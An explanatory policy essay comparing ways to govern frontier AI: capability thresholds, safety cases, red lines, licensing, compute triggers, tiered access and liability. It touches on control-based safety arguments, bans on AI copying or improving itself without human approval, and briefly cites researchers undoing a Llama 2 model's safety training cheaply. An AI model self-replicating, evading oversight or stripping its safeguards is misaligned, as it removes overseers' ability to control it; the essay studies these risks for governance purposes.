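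A developer that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason to deny crossing it, but would have little to lose by being candid if no pause were required. Having someone else decide whether the threshold has been crossed would avoid this trade-off. METR came close to doing this in November, but it could not publish its main evidence or require Anthropic to do anything.

The disclosure also did not make clear when outside review becomes compulsory. One rule in Anthropic's policy requires it when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model the company has concluded crosses the threshold. Anthropic has met the threshold but has not named any such model. Review could still happen without that rule, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request it and the company's plan for this threshold includes it. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

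### Why levels go out of date

Tests stop being useful when models pass nearly all of them, because a model that passes the hardest available test may be just good enough to pass or far better. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

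Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow, as AISI found in its cyber tests. If a level relies on tests with a fixed computing budget, it becomes less cautious as computing gets cheaper. Suppose an attacker can afford one attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the price falls by three-quarters, the same money buys four attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 19 per cent, even though the model has not changed. Since 2024 Anthropic has tried to match the effort it expects from real attackers in its tests. This is better than a fixed budget, but it requires a new guess about that effort each time prices fall.

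Models can improve after testing too. Anthropic estimates that improvements made after training triple a model's effective compute each year. At that rate, a model with half the effective compute needed to cross a threshold would reach it in under eight months. A developer can retest such a model and add safeguards. If it has already published the weights, it can still retest the model but cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

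The slowest studies are the most out of date when they finish. If an ability doubles every four months, it doubles twice during an eight-month study, so by the end the models studied are a quarter as capable as the newest.

The best-known measure of how fast models are improving is METR's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR once estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the organisation's 2026 update, calculates that it is now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

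| Time from testing to decision | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 56% |
| 8 months | 45% | 25% | 22% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| 18 months | 17% | 4% | 3% |

Each percentage gives the time horizon of the models tested as a share of the newest models' horizon. At the current rate, by the end of an eight-month study, the models tested have just over a fifth of the newest models' horizon. These figures concern software, and biological abilities may improve at a different rate. A model with five times the horizon is not necessarily five times as dangerous. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, though METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the opposite. Even at the older, slower rate, the newest models would have more than twice the horizon of those in the study.

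### Who can loosen a level, and with what notice

Someone has to revise the levels, and whoever can do so quickly can usually also weaken them quickly.

| Method | Who can loosen the level | How fast | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | At Anthropic, the board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Days or weeks, if the board is willing | Possibly none |
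| Scheduled review | Usually the developer | At the next review, often once a year | The date is known but the outcome is not |
| Delegated act in the EU | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Several months | A draft, then normally three months for objections |
| US agency rule | The agency, subject to the courts | Often more than a year | A published draft, a comment period and usually 30 days before the rule takes effect |
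| Early-warning margin | Whoever sets it; faster progress also erodes it without any decision | At once | None, unless someone is measuring the pace |
| Expiry date | Anyone who can block renewal | On the expiry date | The date is in the rule from the start |

Anthropic's board must consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the policy but does not need the trust's consent. Karnofsky rejects the idea that the company can revise its commitments at any time, because the February rewrite took about a year. But the next four versions arrived between 27 and 43 days apart, and two of them changed thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, but the current policy lets it publish a version on the day it takes effect.

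Scheduled reviews make developers less likely to neglect their levels. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but lets them make changes between reviews and explain those changes up to 30 days later. The requirement therefore limits how long a developer can go without reviewing its levels, but doesn't slow a developer that wants to relax them. At tenfold yearly growth, annual reviews are also too infrequent to be the only way of tightening levels.

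Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or the other indicators that identify the most capable models, through a delegated act, which is faster than ordinary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can each block the change. But this power covers only the criteria for which models get closer scrutiny. The tiers that determine what safeguards a model needs remain in each developer's own framework, so the developer can change them without waiting for the EU institutions.

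American agencies offer the strongest protection against sudden loosening. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency could not scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without a reasoned explanation. The procedures that protect against loosening also slow an agency that wants to tighten a rule. If tightening a rule takes 18 months, the newest models at the end will have about 30 times the time horizon of those the agency studied at the start.

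Early-warning margins reduce the need for quick revisions if they are wide enough. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute was growing 35-fold a year. At that rate, the sixfold margin in its first policy represented about six months of progress, and an eight-month study would have needed a margin of about 11-fold. If progress were twice as fast, the sixfold margin would last only three months, so a fixed margin gives the least warning when progress is fastest. A regulator could instead set the margin in months and recalculate the compute equivalent from the latest measured pace, allowing extra time to build the safeguards.

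Putting an expiry date on a rule forces a decision, but it favours whoever benefits if the rule lapses. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress had limited it to ten years and did not renew it. For AI, it would be safer to put the expiry date on a finding that a model is below a threshold. After six months, say, the developer would have to apply the stricter safeguards until it had tested the model again. Any delay in retesting would then burden the developer, which is the party best able to avoid it.

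Authorities could also make it harder to loosen a level than to tighten one. A developer or regulator could tighten a level immediately and review the change afterwards, but loosening one would require 90 days' notice. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard until August 2025. When it activated ASL-3 in May, it would have had to meet the stricter standard or admit publicly that it did not.

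A waiting period would also delay corrections. Anthropic would have had to keep its threshold for novel weapons for three more months after finding that the wording, read literally, covered many existing models. An independent reviewer could shorten the wait after checking which models the old and new wordings would cover. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's public record of its safety goals, preserves the original text and target date of a goal to find more ways around its own safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. The company completed that goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A similar record for thresholds, listing the models that each change released from stricter safeguards, would show whether the company had corrected a faulty threshold or avoided a sound one.

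## What could be used instead of a ladder of levels?

A ladder of levels works best when dangerous abilities arrive in the expected order. Developers now set separate thresholds for different dangers, which helps when a model can hack long before it can help with biological weapons. But under this approach, developers have no duty to respond to an ability that has no threshold. Anthropic, for example, had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview.

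Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed other ways to decide when a developer owes the public more protection. The table compares them with levels.

| Scheme | What triggers a duty | Who decides | How outsiders check | If abilities arrive in an unexpected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | A test result past a threshold | Whoever wrote the levels | Repeat the tests | Misses any danger without a threshold |
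| Safety arguments | A plan to train or release a system | A reviewer, then the company's leaders or a regulator | Look for gaps in the reasoning and evidence | Covers any danger that the developer or reviewer thinks of |
| Prohibitions | Building or using a named capability | A legislature or treaty, then a regulator or court | Tests, inspections and investigations | Applies at once to a named ability and ignores the rest |
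| Licensing | A plan to release a model, or to train one | A public agency | The agency examines the model or the plan | The agency can refuse because of a new danger, if the law allows it |
| Training computation | A set number of operations | A legislature or agency | Chip and training records | Imposes the same duties whatever the model can do |
| Company-based regulation | The company's size or spending | A regulator | Inspect the company | Covers all the company's models and nobody else's |
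| Tiers of access | A user's request for a capability | A body that assigns each system a tier | Identity checks and usage logs | The most dangerous ability sets the tier |
| Liability and insurance | Harm, or the purchase of insurance | Courts and insurers | Lawsuits and insurers' inspections | Covers any kind of harm, but mostly afterwards |

### Safety arguments

A safety argument, or safety case, starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies which system the case covers and who can use it. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims.

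Their sketch of a case concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer must show that the model has less than one chance in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that the model lacks the necessary abilities, citing test results, reports from outside attackers and a forecast of later improvements. Once better tools or extra training improve the model beyond a stated allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

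*Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer can make for a model's safety, and illustrates them with a robber who will not steal a diamond. The developer can argue from inability, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe (the robber is an infant), or from control, that restrictions would prevent one (the robber is in jail). It can also argue from trustworthiness, that the model reliably acts in people's interests (the robber does not steal), or from deference, that a credible AI adviser has judged the model safe (the head of the security service vouches for the diamond). In 2024 no AI system was credible enough to support a deference argument.

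This variety of arguments helps when abilities arrive in an unexpected order, because a developer can use an inability argument for biology and a control argument for cyberattacks in the same safety case. Buhl and colleagues want an independent reviewer to examine the case before a board or regulator decides. They think safety cases suit an industry with few developers, where experts cannot yet write reliable rules and companies know more than officials do.

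The main objection is that standards of proof will vary. One reviewer might accept expert opinion that a model cannot help novices make a weapon, and another might require a laboratory trial. Buhl and colleagues concede that enforcement would depend heavily on the regulator's judgement, and that outsiders may struggle to check a long, technical and partly secret document.

A numerical objective doesn't remove the problem, because the argument that a system meets it may be wrong. Suppose the objective is a risk below one in ten million. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets it, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the case contains a serious mistake and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times the objective. To meet the objective, the chance of such a mistake would have to be below one in 10,000, and no reviewer could vouch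 for that in so new a field.

Safety engineers have a different complaint, which is that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of what a finished model fails to do. The case that an aircraft is safe rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on successful test flights. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

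They also ask who decides which hazards a safety case must cover. Training can give a model the wrong goal, for example, but a case limited to catastrophes may ignore this until the likely damage reaches billions of dollars. Some risk will remain after every reasonable precaution, and in older industries a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. If the AI developer is the risk owner, safety cases have the same problem as levels that a company writes for itself.

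Common templates could make the standard of proof more consistent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into standard types that developers can reuse. It also explains that methods from aviation and nuclear engineering fit AI badly because they depend on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI system's behaviour changes with its prompts, tools and further training.

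### Prohibited capabilities

A red line bans a capability or use outright. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which called on governments to enforce such limits. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In September 2025 more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to the OECD. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, but none was in place by early December.

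Microsoft joined the discussion on 8 December with *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further in a blog post. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would bar private companies from two things: AI applications designed to break encryption, and autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited computing power, in which AI builds ever more capable AI without meaningful human oversight.

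Both bans would be hard to apply as worded. A general model might find a flaw in a cipher even if nobody designed it to break encryption. Cryptographers also test ciphers by attacking them, so a broad ban could stop companies from finding weaknesses before criminals do. A literal ban on self-improvement with unlimited computing power would never apply, because every company's computing budget is limited. "Meaningful" oversight also needs a definition, since an engineer who approves 500 AI-written changes to a new model in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each.

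Microsoft partly deals with this by proposing "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research, a ladder with stronger safeguards and limits as autonomy, capability and risk increase, and a prohibition at the top.

AI researchers are divided about red lines for automated research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, held in August and September 2025. A precise line, such as a benchmark score, can stop matching the danger it is meant to represent, while a vague one is hard to enforce. A line might also block useful work if drawn too early, and would be useless if drawn too late. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Sceptics often preferred compulsory reporting. One former employee of a leading developer nevertheless called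 red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least transparent. Most of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

Existing bans mostly avoid the problem of measuring capabilities by restricting how people use AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Their prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do. A prosecutor can more easily prove that someone used AI for fraud than that a model had a forbidden ability, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

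A ban on a capability also becomes harder to maintain over time. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, a capability that costs $100 million in computing today will cost less than $5 million in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that probably nobody can prevent a specific capability indefinitely. It suggests using the time before new abilities spread to understand them and prepare defences.

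### Approval before release

Under a licensing scheme, a developer may not release a model until an agency approves it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested licensing the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development. Microsoft now wants compulsory government testing before release, and Constantin reports that the company wants Congress to let officials halt releases they consider too dangerous. A power to halt is weaker than a licence because it allows a developer to release a model if officials do nothing.

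An agency that examines the whole model can respond to a danger nobody had listed, but developers cannot plan around criteria they have not seen. After the Trump administration restricted two advanced models, Smith told Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Publishing the criteria would help developers plan, but it would also bring back something like levels.

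The law must also define which models need approval. Microsoft would require government testing only for models at the "true frontier" and would exempt open-weight models, to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks the plan looks like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. The exemption weakens that criticism, since many small developers would not have to submit their models for testing. But it also means that open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released, would not have to be tested beforehand.

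A licence for release does not cover models that a company keeps for itself. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. A licence for training would cover these internal models, but the agency would have to decide before the model existed. It could judge the developer's security, plans and record, which makes this kind of licence closer to regulating the company.

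### Computation and company size

Some triggers require no test of what a model can do. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six, because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and another four to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold.

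Computation is also fairly easy to check because large training runs need many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes from a single open study that inspectors can detect a hidden facility equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a facility could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month.

A fixed threshold for training computation goes out of date. As methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less computation, so some fall below the threshold. At a 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the start would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. Cheaper chips also let more developers train ordinary models above the threshold. Training computation leaves out the extra computation a model uses while answering, which can greatly improve its performance on cyber tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility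 Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) therefore proposes using training computation to set a system's minimum tier and letting other evidence raise it.

Regulating the company avoids having to classify each model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary, while which companies are at the frontier changes more slowly. A regulator could oversee all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its research practices and security. If a model turned out to have an unexpected ability, the regulator would already have authority over it.

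*From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes how a law could first require companies to meet a broad principle, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how each company complied, perhaps from permanent desks in its offices, and turn the best practices into specific rules as they learned more. This approach depends on regulators who can tell a good method from a poor one, and someone would still have to define "acceptable".

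Company-based regulation would miss a start-up that trains an open model to attack computer networks, as would any rule that exempts companies with low revenue. A legislature could close this gap by covering any company that is large or has a model with a specified dangerous ability, but regulators would then need to test for that ability.

### Rules about who may use a capability

Developers' frameworks mainly describe what the developer must do as its models improve. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body administer rules about who may use each system. Their three tiers are learning, exploration and full-scale frontier AI. Anyone could download a learning system and use it anonymously. Researchers and businesses would get more capable systems, with registration and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, through a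 service that records their activity and can cut them off.

The administering body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences could be in the field where people use it, and its intended use and safety record. It would then assign the whole system the highest tier reached on any of these four scales. A developer could not lower the tier of a powerful hacking model by calling it a classroom tool, because the model's abilities would still require the higher tier. The rule also works well when abilities appear in an unexpected order, as long as the tests cover them.

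Its drawback is that one dangerous ability can restrict many harmless uses. A translator might need to pass an identity check because the model they use is also good at finding software flaws. Developers could offer a less capable version, but they would have to show that users could not easily restore the missing abilities. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used less than $200 of computing to undo the safety training of an open Llama 2 model.

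For this reason they would not allow public downloads of frontier weights. Once someone has published the weights, rules on access depend on other companies. Microsoft wants computing providers to identify customers who obtain frontier-scale computing power, and model providers to identify customers with access to high-risk capabilities. Checks by cloud companies could catch a criminal who rents thousands of chips to run an open model, but not one who runs it at home.

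### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes, without telling it in advance which safeguards to use. A well-known negligence test, from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 5 to 1 per cent. It prevents $40 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If it cut the chance only to 4 per cent, it would prevent $10 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

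Liability can be applied to any kind of harm, whatever order models gain abilities in, but it works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a model with one chance in 1,000 per year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $2 million, and it would save money by not buying a $20 million filter that removed the risk completely.

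Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for more of that risk every year. An insurer could inspect the company's safeguards and charge less if they were good. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and they have far more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. They might also refuse to cover a flaw that could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry private insurance, pooling further costs across the industry and capping their total liability, but Congress had to choose the amounts.

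Victims of AI-assisted crime would also have to prove that the model's help mattered. This would be difficult if the attacker used several models, or ran an open one that left no records with its developer. Written evidence from before the release could help. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a safety case afterwards to assess whether the developer was negligent.

### The thresholds that remain

Most of these schemes still need a threshold. A safety case needs an objective, a prohibition needs a test for a breach, and tiers of access need boundaries. Licensing and company-based regulation need a rule about who they apply to, and compulsory insurance needs a minimum amount of cover. Ordinary negligence law comes closest to working without a threshold, because a court can weigh the cost of precautions against the harm case by case.

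These thresholds do not all have to be equally accurate. A computation trigger can be crude if it is only a first filter, because the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake just loses some time on an assessment. A biological threshold used to decide on release has to be more accurate, since a dangerous model cleared by mistake may help someone make a weapon.

Safety cases combine easily with levels. Feakins and colleagues explain that in older industries, a risk assessment sets a "safety integrity level", and engineers then show how the system reaches it. They see AI developers' levels as a possible equivalent, though AI has no industry standard like the one carmakers use. A common level could set how much protection the public gets, and each developer could argue for its own way of providing it.

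Prohibitions can also be combined with levels. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grades dangerous capabilities in the company's models as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft can keep using those grades while asking Congress to ban some activities altogether.

Combining levels with liability requires more care. A court could treat a breach of a common level as evidence of negligence, and an insurer could charge more for models at higher levels. But if meeting the level legally protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to deal with dangers the level left out.

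### One model under three schemes

A hypothetical model matches Claude Mythos Preview at cyberattacks but is weak in biology. In a laboratory trial, it raises novices' success rate only from 10 to 11 per cent. It can work for hours on its own. As in the earlier example, it has 100 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developer wants to offer it to the public as a study aid.

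Under a scheme based on safety arguments, the developer can cover biology fairly briefly by showing that the model is too weak to help much. It cannot make that argument for cyberattacks, so it must rely on control. Suppose the regulator wants to keep added harm to no more than $1 billion a year. By Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates, a model this capable would add about $39 billion under public access with filters and $0.32 billion if only vetted users could reach it. The developer could therefore make a case for vetted access but not for its public study aid.

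Toh and Jain's rules would put the model in the frontier tier because of its hacking ability, and its capacity to work for long periods without supervision would also support that placement. Its weakness in biology and its educational purpose would not change the tier. Even for harmless homework, students could use it only through a vetted organisation that kept records. The developer would not need to estimate the harm in dollars, but it could not publish the weights.

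Under the EU's computation trigger, the model would not be presumed to pose a systemic risk, because its training took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The European Commission could still classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds, but until then EU rules would not require the developer to assess the danger of cyberattacks. If the developer had trained the model on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the total would have been 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer would then have had to assess the model for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, although the extra tokens would probably have changed the model's abilities very little.
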